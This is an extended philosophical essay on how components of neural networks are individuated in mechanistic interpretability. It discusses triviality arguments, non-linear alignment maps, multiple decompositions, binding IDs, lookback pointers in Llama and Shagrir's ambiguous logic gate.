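Under this approach, a component is whatever plays the role of a variable in the algorithm, so what counts as a component depends on which alignment maps we allow. The trained equality network has no component that compares the second pair if variables must correspond to groups of neurons, but it has one if we allow rotations. If we allow any one-to-one map, the second circuit also has such a component.

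### The triviality argument

Philosophers had worried about overly generous definitions of implementation long before anyone applied them to trained networks. Hilary Putnam suggested in 1967 that a system implements a computation if some mapping between their states makes the system's changes match the steps of the computation. He later turned against such accounts, and his argument of 1988 and John Searle's of 1992 are the best-known versions of an objection that can be put as follows:

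1. A system implements a computation if some mapping pairs its successive physical states with the computation's successive states.
2. A rock warming in the sun passes through a long series of different physical states.
3. Nothing restricts the choice of mapping, so we can pair those states with the steps of any computation that is no longer than the series.
4. The rock therefore implements every such computation, and it tells us nothing about a brain to say that it implements one.

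For example, if a program alternates between ON and OFF, we can map the rock's first and third temperatures to ON and its second and fourth to OFF. David Chalmers rejected the first premise in 1996. He required the system to have separate parts corresponding to the parts of the computational state, with matching causal relations between them. The rock fails this test because the mapping covers only the temperatures that actually occurred, not what would have happened if a part of the state had been different. Causal abstraction has the same requirements, so it seemed safe from the objection.

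Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it isn't safe if alignment maps can be as complicated as we like. Their version of the argument is:

1. A network implements an algorithm if, under some one-to-one translation of each layer's activations, interchange interventions on the network and the algorithm have the same effects.
2. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
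3. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
4. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
5. The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable, in the right order, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
6. The network solves the task.
7. Given premises 2 to 6, a suitable translation exists for every algorithm that solves the same task.
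8. The network therefore implements all of those algorithms.

Step 7, the theorem, holds because each layer's activations still determine the whole input. A complicated enough translation can therefore use them to calculate the value any variable in the algorithm should have, and put that value in its own coordinate. If a researcher changes the coordinate, the reverse translation picks an activation that makes the remaining layers give the answer the algorithm requires. Premise 4 guarantees that such an activation exists. As in the second circuit for comparing pairs, the translation does much of the algorithm's computation.

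Premises 2 to 6 are fairly modest. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy premise 3, at least with unlimited numerical precision. They admit that premise 4 can fail, since the architecture of some language models might rule out certain outputs. Premise 1 is the most questionable, as it was in the older argument, because it places no limit on the translation.

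The researchers also tried to learn translations, since proving that one exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. They compared three kinds of alignment map: one that left the neurons as they were, one that applied a linear transformation much like a rotation, and one that used a reversible neural network, which could be non-linear. On hierarchical equality, the linear maps matched the three-gate algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the gates are in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, all the layers matched almost perfectly, so this evidence about location disappeared. The most complex maps scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

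They obtained a more striking result with the Pythia language models on indirect object identification. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". Only the two larger of the four models tested learned the task, but they still aligned the algorithm with all four using non-linear maps, and the match was essentially perfect for versions with random weights. In the largest model, which has 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000.

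The theorem does not imply this result, because an untrained model fails premise 6. The result therefore suggests that a powerful map can supply an ability the network lacks. If so, a high interchange score is not evidence that the network has the component.

But a non-linear map did not succeed with every algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that copies the first object in the hierarchical equality task and then computes the answer in a single step. Accuracy stayed around 50% for all three kinds of map, on a task with only two possible answers. Further tests suggested that the information was present in the network and that the map was too small to use it. Geiger, Harding and Icard emphasise how hard such maps are to learn. Some algorithms that a network implements only in the theorem's sense may therefore matter little in practice, but the results for untrained language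 models show that others do matter.

### How many explanations fit one small network

Rival decompositions can also arise without complicated maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for a computer to check nearly every candidate explanation. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if its two inputs differ. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

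They searched in two ways. In the first, they chose an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched its variables under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total. In the second, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and then for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

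To see where the second total comes from, suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its value is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we count values of 1 and above as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on". The choices for several neurons multiply, as long as the labels remain consistent from one layer to the next. The count excludes interpretations that merely swap 0 and 1, as in Block's example of the voltages.

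The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median number of matches with an algorithm, among networks that had any, rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the numbers, but going beyond about four functions didn't reduce them further. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone.

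These totals probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a value that passes unchanged through two layers is present in both. Their test for circuits is also weak, because it removes the rest of the network. The six-piece circuit that Bushnaq and colleagues found for "her" passed such a test but failed a stricter one, and the stricter test might also eliminate many of the 85 circuits. It is less clear that this test would eliminate the 159 matches, which had already passed every interchange intervention on the relevant variables.

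### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious response to the triviality theorem is to allow only linear alignment maps, as most research already does. This restriction is reasonable for networks whose layers begin by multiplying activations by a matrix, because later components can use linearly stored information without much further processing. It also rules out the most implausible results. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained, and their accuracy improved along with the model's performance.

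However, some networks store information non-linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a list of symbols. The networks represented each symbol by the direction of a vector and its place in the list by the vector's length. Two places in the list can therefore share a direction, and no rotation gives each place its own coordinates. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count along a curve, but this isn't a counterexample, because the curve lies mostly in a few dimensions that a linear map can pick out.

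This evidence is weaker than it looks because in most of the searches, researchers assumed that variables are linear and would have missed any that were not. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers may miss real components if they use only linear maps, but they can find components in anything if they allow unrestricted maps, and they have no agreed way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Earlier researchers had the same difficulty with probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's activations, and never resolved it. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy, so even they may partly learn the task themselves.

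The restriction also does not make decompositions unique. Méloux and colleagues assigned variables to groups of neurons without any rotation, which is stricter than allowing linear maps, and still found 159 matches. And because the restriction limits the form of internal states, anyone who adopts it no longer identifies components by causal role alone.

### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

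A second response is to require an alignment map to work on inputs not used to construct it. This exposes some bad maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. A map that had found the model's own way of tracking word order should have worked for any familiar name.

Geiger, Harding and Icard defend a similar requirement by asking what we want from an explanation. Suppose a child correctly compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and we say the child uses the three-gate algorithm. We would then expect the child to compare pairs of arrows correctly too, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child failed, we would conclude that the supposed "same" state represented sameness only within a limited range. The three also cite Jing Huang and colleagues, who found that variables identified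 with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and the unfamiliar versions gave the price in a different currency.

The requirement is useful, but it doesn't rule out the maps that the theorem proves exist, because the theorem covers every input in a countable set. For any algorithm that solves the task, some map works on all possible texts, including those with new names. Testing on new inputs narrows the range of maps that researchers are likely to learn from a sample, but the other maps still exist. The result also depends on how the test inputs differ from the training data. In the main experiments, the maps worked on new sentences but failed when the names were new too.

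Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore accept the theorem's conclusion but deny that it is damaging. In their view, a network implements every algorithm for which a translation exists, because the translation lets us control the network exactly as the algorithm specifies. It doesn't follow that every such algorithm is a good explanation, and they expect good ones to use states "native to how the system works". This separates implementation from explanation, which the triviality argument conflates, but it makes implementation too weak to individuate components by itself. Whether a network has a gate for comparing the second pair now depends on which states are native to the network, and we can't determine that from matching interventions if they also match under translations that use foreign states.

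### Accepting several decompositions

A third response is to stop expecting a single correct decomposition. Williams and colleagues criticise this expectation, which they call the assumption of the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which division is correct, and they can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in one explanation and as a mechanism with its own parts, such as ion channels, in another. Williams and colleagues conclude that we should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a particular purpose. They suggest that the splitting of autoencoder latents seems like a failure partly because researchers assume there must be one true set.

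The hand-built network partly supports them. It implements the three-gate algorithm, which has two intermediate variables, but it also implements a more detailed algorithm with four: whether $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, whether $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$, and the same two facts about the second pair. Each of these four variables corresponds to one neuron in the first hidden layer. The algorithm counts a pair as different if either of its two variables is "yes". The four-variable algorithm also matches the network under every interchange intervention, without any rotation. So the layer has two components in one explanation and four in the other, and there is no need to choose between them. The two-variable algorithm is enough to predict the network's answers, but someone repairing a single neuron needs the four-variable one.

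The two algorithms give different results for one state. If we force $h_3$ and $h_4$ both to be 1, the three-gate rule classifies the pair as the same because the neurons are equal, while the longer algorithm and the network classify it as different. An intervention outside the normal range can therefore distinguish two descriptions that match on every input. We can extend the three-gate description to such states by revising its rule so that a pair counts as the same only if both neurons are 0.

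Pluralism helps less with the XOR networks. All the explanations Méloux and colleagues found concern the same behaviour of the same network at the same level of detail, so different purposes can't account for the differences between them. They point out that physics has two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. If two decompositions of a network were equivalent in this way, we could use whichever was more convenient. But two explanations that assign an AND gate to different neurons may imply changing different neurons to alter the gate. Even an engineer whose only purpose was to alter that gate without affecting the rest of the network would have to find out which explanation was right.

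## What is lost without syntactic individuation

Allowing only linear alignment maps is meant to reduce the number of rival decompositions, and it makes the form of internal states part of the explanation. Someone might prefer to accept several decompositions and leave form out, specifying each component's role without describing the states that pass between components. Such an explanation may not determine when two states, or two components in different models, count as the same. It may also fail to predict how the network will handle untested cases.

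### When two states count as the same

Take again the claim that one component passes information about a city to another, which names the country. The argument that this claim needs syntactic types runs as follows:

1. The claim is general, so it covers thousands of texts about Paris.
2. The activations that pass between the components differ at least slightly from one text to the next.
3. The explanation therefore treats many different activations as one state.
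4. The components' jobs don't determine which activations belong together, because each activation has slightly different causes and effects.
5. The explanation therefore needs a rule about which differences between activations matter to the component that receives them, and such a rule sorts states by their syntactic properties.

A critic could reject step 4 and group activations by the answer they produce. Texts about Paris and texts about Lyon would then carry the same message, because both produce "France". Another component that names each city's river could not work from that message alone, since it has to give the Seine for Paris and the Rhône for Lyon. To group the activations correctly, we have to consider everything that reads them.

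Nicholas Shea faced this problem with much smaller networks. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, asked what carries content in a network whose representations are spread over many units. Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, quotes his four conditions for a good way of typing vehicles. It should:

- capture a property of the mechanism by which the network performs its task;
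- ignore the details of individual weights and patterns of activation;
- be able to apply to different networks trained on the same task;
- help to explain why a network also gets new examples right.

Shea's candidate vehicles are clusters. The activity of a layer with *n* units is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and training often gathers the points for similar examples together. Shea counts a cluster as one vehicle because the next layer treats nearby points alike. Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* gives the example of NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to convert English text into phonemes. Its hidden layer came to separate vowels from consonants, although its training targets were individual phonemes.

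On this view, single units need not represent anything. Shea describes a network for classifying colours that receives 12 light readings, each written as an eight-digit binary number, with one unit for each of the 96 digits. A reading of 211 enters as 11010011, and it is hard to say what the fourth digit represents by itself. Clusters are syntactic only in the weaker sense. Shea allows that a state could represent that there is a snake on the ground without having a part that represents the snake.

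Distance is a poor guide to what a transformer treats alike, however, because different components read the same activations in different ways. Among the activations (3, 1), (3, 5) and (0, 5), the last two are closest together, so a cluster analysis would group them first. But a component that reads only the first number responds identically to the first two and differently to the third, while one that reads only the second number groups them as the cluster analysis does. We can keep Shea's principle, that vehicles are the same if processing treats them alike, but we have to specify which component does the processing.

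Mace doubts that researchers have a principled way to recognise a vehicle when it recurs. Neuroscientists can modify an animal so that its active neurons produce a green fluorescent protein, then look for the same group of neurons on another day or in another animal. But it is unclear whether a match depends on which neurons were active, how they connect to one another, or where they send their signals. Requiring an exact match in every respect would be too strict, because connections vary between brains and change within a brain from moment to moment. Single neurons raise a similar difficulty, since the vehicle could be one spike, a sequence of spikes or the rate of firing.

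In practice, neuroscientists smooth and average their recordings until they can match patterns, a process Mace calls coarse-graining. They also rely on function, counting similar patterns in similar places as the same vehicle if those patterns do the same thing. Mace thinks this is good enough for neuroscience but doesn't show that the matched patterns are the ones the brain uses. Averaging may group distinct vehicles together or remove a detail that the brain's processing depends on.

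Much of this problem comes from the tools for studying brains, which intervene imprecisely and don't let researchers control everything else. Interpretability researchers can record every activation in a transformer and set any of them to an exact value, so they can test directly whether a given head responds differently to two activations. But they also rely on conventions of the kind Mace describes. For example, Leask and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose both used a cut-off of 0.7 for matching latents, but nothing in the models they studied determined that number. A threshold based on how a later component responds would be less arbitrary, though researchers would still have to decide how large a change in the response counts as a difference.

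### Comparing components across models

Researchers can't compare activations directly across models, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary and its width may differ. A head's index within its layer is also arbitrary. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) therefore asks what it could mean for two models to have the same circuit, and proposes five respects in which circuits can correspond. They may perform the same function, occupy similar layers, or develop at a similar point in training. They may also interact with other components in the same way, as every induction head does with an earlier head, or occupy a similar region of weight or activation space.

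Trott tested two of these, position and development, on heads that attend to the previous token. The experiment used nine versions of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. Versions of the same size had the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. At 16 points in training, Trott ran each model on sentences from ten English stories and gave every head *h* a score:

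$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence, and $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of the head's attention from token *i* to the token before it. A five-token sentence with shares of 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7 has a score of 0.85.

The heads appeared at similar points in training. In models of all sizes, the highest score began to rise after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation. The histories of two models correlated at 0.99 on average for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, improved faster and reached higher scores. The heads' location varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed, and across sizes there was only some evidence of a peak in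 the middle layers.

These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they seem. Any two scores that start low, rise at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly, whatever produces them. Trott also stresses in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that the score is "a purely behavioral assessment", which doesn't identify what a head is for. A head that attends to the previous token might copy that token's identity, its position or something else. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) similarly found that heads that may help models interpret ambiguous words emerged at similar points in training in the 14-million and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia. Their attention patterns also don't show what these heads write to the residual stream.

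Trott considers the objection that sharing a function is enough to make two circuits the same. Trott agrees that a shared function is probably the only strictly necessary condition, and treats the others as ways to describe further similarities and increase our confidence that the circuits match. This is sensible if the question is how common a function is. But none of the five conditions requires us to say what a circuit's internal states respond to. The two kinds of induction head perform the same function, and both depend on an earlier head. Their relations to other components distinguish them only if we specify what the earlier head supplies, which is information about the preceding token in one kind and a position in the other.

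A syntactic criterion can handle this case even though activations from different models are not directly comparable. Models with the same vocabulary share their possible inputs and outputs, so we can ask whether two states change with the same differences in the text, and whether the components that read them respond to the same differences. By this test, the marks in two small models count as the same type even if their coordinates differ, and GPT-2's position signal counts as a different type.

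### New names in old roles

Types also matter for prediction. In "Alice lives in France", being the resident is a role and Alice is its filler. Two components could both have the job of linking residents to countries but respond to different things. One that responds to a mark shared by every resident should work for any name the model can mark, while one that responds to particular names may fail with a new one. Fodor argued from systematic abilities to constituents, and Davies from common causes to shared syntactic properties. Researchers can now look for both inside trained models.

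Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, made an early attempt. They gave LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta, texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city. Asked which city Bob lives in, the model should answer "Bangkok". It therefore has to keep track of which country goes with which person. They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract mark, or binding ID, and answers by finding the country whose mark matches the person's. They also proposed that it attaches marks by addition:

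$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The activation for country *a* in pair *k* is the sum of a vector for the country and a vector for the mark. People's names have their own marks, which work the same way.

To test this, the researchers averaged the activations for countries in the second pair over many texts and subtracted the average for the first pair. The countries themselves should cancel out, leaving the difference between the two marks. Adding this difference to France's activation and subtracting it from Thailand's should swap their marks. The table gives the model's accuracy, measured against the original pairs and corrected for general preferences for certain answers.

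| Marks exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Between the two countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Between the two people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Between the countries and between the people | 0.97 | 0.99 |

After one exchange, the model almost always got the pairs the wrong way round. A second exchange (last row) restored the original answers because the marks matched again. If the intervention had merely damaged the activations, repeating it should have made the answers worse. Random vectors had almost no effect.

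Besides typing, these results show that the activation for France behaves as though it has a part for the country and a part for the mark. The model responds to this particular division, because the researchers could replace the mark and leave the country intact. Writing the activation as a sum would not be enough to show that it has these constituents, since 5 is 2 + 3 but also 1 + 4. The connection between Alice and France is less like a sentence, because it consists of two activations at different places in the text with matching marks, much as a suitcase and its owner's ticket carry the same number.

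We couldn't have predicted the reversal from the function of each part alone. If we knew only that the activation for France helps the model answer questions about Alice, we could predict that changing it might spoil the answer. But we would have no reason to expect that one vector, averaged over other countries, would make the model place her in Thailand, or that a second exchange would undo the error.

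The same experiment shows how the form of a state limits what we can infer from its position. Feng and Steinhardt changed the model's positional information so that the two people, or the two countries, gradually moved past each other. The answers hardly changed, so the model was not relying on the words' positions. By contrast, the position signal in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit had a larger effect than the name signal.

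Feng and Steinhardt report binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families, and IDs taken from one task also worked in others. But they also found a question-answering task that the model solved in another way, called direct binding. So two mechanisms that bind people to facts aren't the same component just because they do the same job, and we can't tell from correct answers alone which mechanism produced them.

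### A pointer to the first drink

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined a related mechanism in larger models. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. Bob might fill a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers then ask the model what one character believes a container holds. Their main analysis used 80 stories that Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered correctly, so it concerns how the model succeeds rather than how often.

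According to their hypothesis, the model gives every character, object and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second among items of its kind. It finds the answer to a question about Carla's cup in two steps, which the researchers call lookbacks:

1. The activation at "coffee" contains copies of the ordering IDs for Carla and the cup, which serve as an address, along with the ordering ID of the drink. The question produces matching copies, or pointers, at the end of the text. Attention matches the pointers to the address and brings back the information that the drink is the second one.
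2. "Second" now serves as a pointer itself. The model uses it to find the second drink and copies the word "coffee" to the output.

To test the last step, the researchers wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer to the same question about her cup is "tea", the first drink in that story. They then took the residual stream at the final token of the second story and put it into the model as it processed the first story.

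When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the activation already contained the word itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer". That is the wrong answer in both stories, and the second story doesn't mention beer. But we should expect this answer if the activation contains a pointer to the first drink, because the first drink in the original story is beer.

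This is strong evidence for typing. The same position in the text holds a pointer at one layer and a word at another, and later layers use the two differently. The pointer also has the same effect whatever the first drink is. A causal description on which the final token merely carries information about the answer would have predicted "tea" or "coffee". To predict "beer", it would also have had to specify that the information was about order.

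The evidence for constituents is less direct. In another experiment, the researchers exchanged the addresses and ordering IDs at the drinks' tokens between layers 33 and 38, and the answers changed as predicted. But they exchanged both together, so the result doesn't show that the model can keep one while the other changes. They did locate several of the proposed variables in small subspaces of the activations, which would make separate replacements possible.

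Two other studies from 2025 extend these findings to tasks with less natural language. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière trained a transformer on short programs such as "a = 4, b = a, c = b". To find c, the model must follow a chain of up to four assignments and ignore irrelevant ones. During training, it first guessed among the numbers, then learned to favour early assignments, and finally learned to follow the chains. Interventions indicated that it used the residual stream as addressable memory and that certain heads moved information between positions.

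The second stage shows that correct answers are not enough to establish that the model follows chains. A rule that favours early assignments succeeds whenever the relevant number comes early, so we could mistake that rule for chain-following if we relied on a causal description based on those programs. With evidence about the addresses, we could correct this mistake and would expect the model to succeed with new combinations of variables and numbers. That evidence shows that the model types states by their place in a chain. To show constituents as well, an experiment would have to change either a variable's value or its address while holding the other fixed, and get the corresponding answer.

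In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yukang Yang and colleagues studied patterns of arbitrary tokens, such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. They describe three kinds of head. The first converts tokens into abstract variables according to which tokens match, the second continues the pattern of variables, and the third retrieves the token that the predicted variable stands for. If two different tokens both produce the state for A, later heads can treat them alike, which is typing in the weaker sense. The state needn't contain the token, so this kind of typing doesn't by itself mean that the state has constituents. We can predict from this description of the heads that the model will continue patterns of unfamiliar tokens, but only because the term "abstract variable" already implies which differences between tokens the second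 kind of head ignores.

### Composing functions by position

The most detailed account of such a mechanism concerns a small transformer trained on an artificial language. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, gave it prompts that assign colours to symbols and define functions by example. Suppose a prompt includes these assignments:

- A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- B S D = pink blue pink

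The function S therefore gives the colour of its second symbol, then the first, then the second again. For the prompt A S B, the correct output is "blue red blue". The model produced the correct output for 94% of 2,000 new prompts, each combining assignments and functions in a way that did not occur in training.

The circuit works in three steps. In the definition of S, the symbols B and D are in positions 1 and 3, so the circuit records the output "pink blue pink" as 3, 1, 3. In the question, A is in position 1 and B is in position 3, so the circuit gives red the index 1 and blue the index 3. It then outputs the colours with indices 3, 1 and 3, which gives "blue red blue".

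To test this, the researchers swapped the position information of the two symbols in the question without changing the symbols. The main output head switched its attention from the correct colour to the other one, and the model's accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Shuffling positions at random didn't produce the same systematic switch. Other heads also contribute to the output and partly compensate, which is why accuracy didn't fall further.

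The exchange is evidence for constituents because it changes a symbol's position while preserving its identity. It is less complete evidence than Feng and Steinhardt's intervention, which reversed nearly every answer. The language also has only nine symbols and six colours, so the tests required new combinations of familiar fillers, and we don't know how the model would handle a symbol it had never seen.

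Tang and colleagues emphasise that the circuit applies functions without encoding what any of them means. Their linear probes, trained on the model's activations, identified the function no better than chance. But this doesn't show that the model has no representation of the function, because the indices 3, 1, 3, spread over the three colours in the definition, specify exactly what S does. The circuit seems to have a description of the function in parts but no single label for it.

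On a purely causal description, some heads extract a pattern from the definition and others apply it to the question. This description correctly predicts that the model will apply familiar kinds of function to new combinations of symbols, but it gives us no reason to expect trouble if we write the function symbol first, as in "S A B". Tang and colleagues found that moving the function symbol reduced the model's performance to chance. They conclude that the model always treats position 2 as the function symbol's position. Someone who knew that the circuit works with positions could at least have suspected the problem, since the change puts A in position 2, where the model had only ever been given function symbols.

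### Does the causal description already contain the form?

A defender of individuation by causal role can point out that the evidence for binding IDs, pointers and position indices comes mostly from interventions. A binding ID is whatever leads the model to choose one country rather than another, which is a causal property. So a causal description that includes these interventions already contains everything syntactic individuation was supposed to add.

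This is correct for syntax in the weaker sense, because what a component responds to is a causal fact about it. Syntactic individuation is therefore one way to describe causes in more detail, and the experiments don't show that causal explanation needs a non-causal ingredient. They do count against stopping at a description of what each component does, as homuncular explanation permits. "This head retrieves the country" is also a causal description, but it doesn't explain why swapping two marks reverses the answers.

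The defender may have in mind a complete causal description, such as a list of the network's weights. The weights determine every answer, including the failures on "S A B". But a researcher with only the weights would have to run the network to learn how it responds to a new prompt, which would not be a prediction from an explanation. The list also doesn't sort activations into types. To predict that exchanging marks will have the same effect for Peru and Japan as for France and Thailand, we have to know that the relevant computation doesn't depend on which countries are involved.

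A better version of the reply relies on generalising over inputs. After testing a hundred texts with different names and countries, a researcher can reasonably expect the next pair to work too, without knowing how the model stores any of them. For ordinary names, this prediction will often be as good as one based on binding IDs, so form adds less to everyday prediction than arguments about systematicity suggest. Binding IDs don't guarantee success either, because the model must be able to attach one to the new name, and it may solve a differently worded task by direct binding.

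Form helps most with interventions and with cases unlike those tested. The hundred texts give no reason to expect that moving a pointer between stories will produce "beer", and they don't show which changes to the task would matter. In Tang's model, we could replace one familiar symbol with another indefinitely and find that the rule still held, then reduce the model's performance to chance by moving a single symbol one place to the left.

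The defender can add these facts to the causal description as researchers discover them. But a list of interventions covers only the cases on it. To extend it to an untested country, the defender has to say that the component will respond in the same way because it responds only to the mark. The defender is then sorting the component's incoming states by a non-semantic property that affects processing, which is what syntactic individuation requires.

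## What is lost without semantic individuation

We can explain how a language model links Alice to France by saying that two binding marks match and that later components respond to the match. This explanation sorts the marks by form and doesn't depend on what they represent. Some philosophers think it is incomplete. They argue that a system's causal structure doesn't determine what the system computes, and that we can't explain its successes and mistakes without mentioning content.

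### A gate with three ranges of voltage

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a gate that distinguishes low (L, 0 to 3 volts), medium (M, 4 to 6) and high (H, 7 to 10) voltages. It outputs H if both inputs are H, L if both are L, and M otherwise. The last two columns of the table show two different ways to translate each row into binary digits.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If only H counts as 1 | If M and H count as 1 |
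|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | H | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H | M | M | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H | L | M | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| M | H | M | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| M | M | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| M | L | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| L | H | M | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| L | M | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| L | L | L | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If only H counts as 1, the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. If M also counts as 1, the gate outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate.

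Both descriptions of this gate treat low voltages as 0 and high voltages as 1, but they differ over whether medium voltages count as 0 or 1. Block's two-voltage gate can also be described as AND or as OR, but only by swapping the labels 0 and 1. The usual restrictions on mappings, which are meant to block the supposed result that a rock implements every program, exclude neither description of the present gate. Both groupings cover all nine rows, including combinations that may never occur, and both put neighbouring voltages together.

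The ambiguity carries over to larger circuits. Shagrir describes a second gate that outputs H if exactly one input is H, L if both are L, and M otherwise. It is an EXCLUSIVE-OR gate if only H counts as 1, and an OR gate if M does too. Sending the same two inputs to both gates gives Block's adder on the first grouping and a pair of OR gates on the second. Two H inputs produce H and M, which is "10", the correct sum, on the first grouping and "11" on the second.

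Shagrir's argument, slightly simplified, is:

1. A physical system can implement several abstract structures at once, as this gate implements AND and OR.
2. When we classify systems by what they compute, we may count one of these structures in one context and another in a different context.
3. Something must therefore determine which structure counts in a given context.
4. What determines it is, at least in part, what the system's states represent.
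5. So what a system computes depends partly on content.

To support the second premise, Shagrir imagines a sensor that implements two structures and uses the first to perform a visual task. Someone then moves it to a place where it uses the second to perform an auditory task. He thinks we would now group it with other devices that use the second structure for that task, even if they don't implement the first.

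For the fourth premise, suppose that L and M both represent apples and H represents oranges. We would then group L with M and say that the gate computes AND. If M came to represent oranges, we would group it with H and say that the gate computes OR, even though every voltage behaves as before. Shagrir doesn't claim that every change of content changes the computation. If the states represented green and red things instead, the grouping and the computation would stay the same.

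### Whether structure or function can decide

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst rejects the second premise in *Individuation Without Representation* (2016). He argues that a pattern of voltages like the one in the first three columns is enough to identify the computation. We can use the gate to perform the logical functions AND and OR, but neither makes it the computing device it is. On this view, an adder whose gates distinguish three ranges is computationally different from one whose gates distinguish two, even though both add. Dewhurst admits that, taken to the extreme, his argument may imply that no two physical systems ever perform the same computation, because no two have exactly the same structure. He suggests that experts might decide which physical differences are relevant, but he is unsure how best to respond.

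Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids part of this problem by replacing the voltages with three arbitrary labels, A, B and C. A device that used water pressure would then count as equivalent to Shagrir's gate if it had the same nine rows. But a device with three levels would still not be equivalent to one with two. Coelho Mollo thinks this is right, since the three-level device can do more.

Shagrir replies by imagining a batch of sensors that all do their job by implementing the same structure. If we discovered that some of them also distinguished a further range of voltages, we would still say that they all computed the same thing. Scientists also leave such extra distinctions out of their explanations. They can explain how Block's machine adds by saying that it combines AND with EXCLUSIVE-OR, whatever else its gates can distinguish. Shagrir also points out that leaving the choice to experts requires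 several structures for them to choose from. If they may choose one coarser than the full table, they are doing what the second premise describes.

This part of the dispute is largely about the word "computation". The full table is enough to predict everything the gate will do, so calling it an AND gate adds nothing about its behaviour. The coarser description does tell us how this gate resembles others. But we can state that resemblance without mentioning content, by saying that both devices implement AND on some natural grouping, and Shagrir himself regards implementation as non-semantic. His case therefore depends on whether anything other than content can determine which grouping applies.

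Gualtiero Piccinini thinks that function can settle what the gate computes. He accepts that we have to look outside the gate, but only to see what its inputs and outputs do there. Suppose the output controls an arm, which moves if the output is H and stays still otherwise. The arm's behaviour then gives us a reason to group L with M, and so to say that the gate computes AND.

Shagrir answers that we may have only moved the ambiguity to the arm. If M produces a medium movement and H a large one, the gate computes AND if only large movements count as movements, and OR if medium ones count too. We could look instead at what the arm reaches. Perhaps only large movements reach apples, but medium ones may reach small apples, and then the ambiguity returns. Shagrir claims only that nobody has shown that such a "wide" function always settles whether the gate computes AND or OR, and he leaves open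 that one could sometimes do so.

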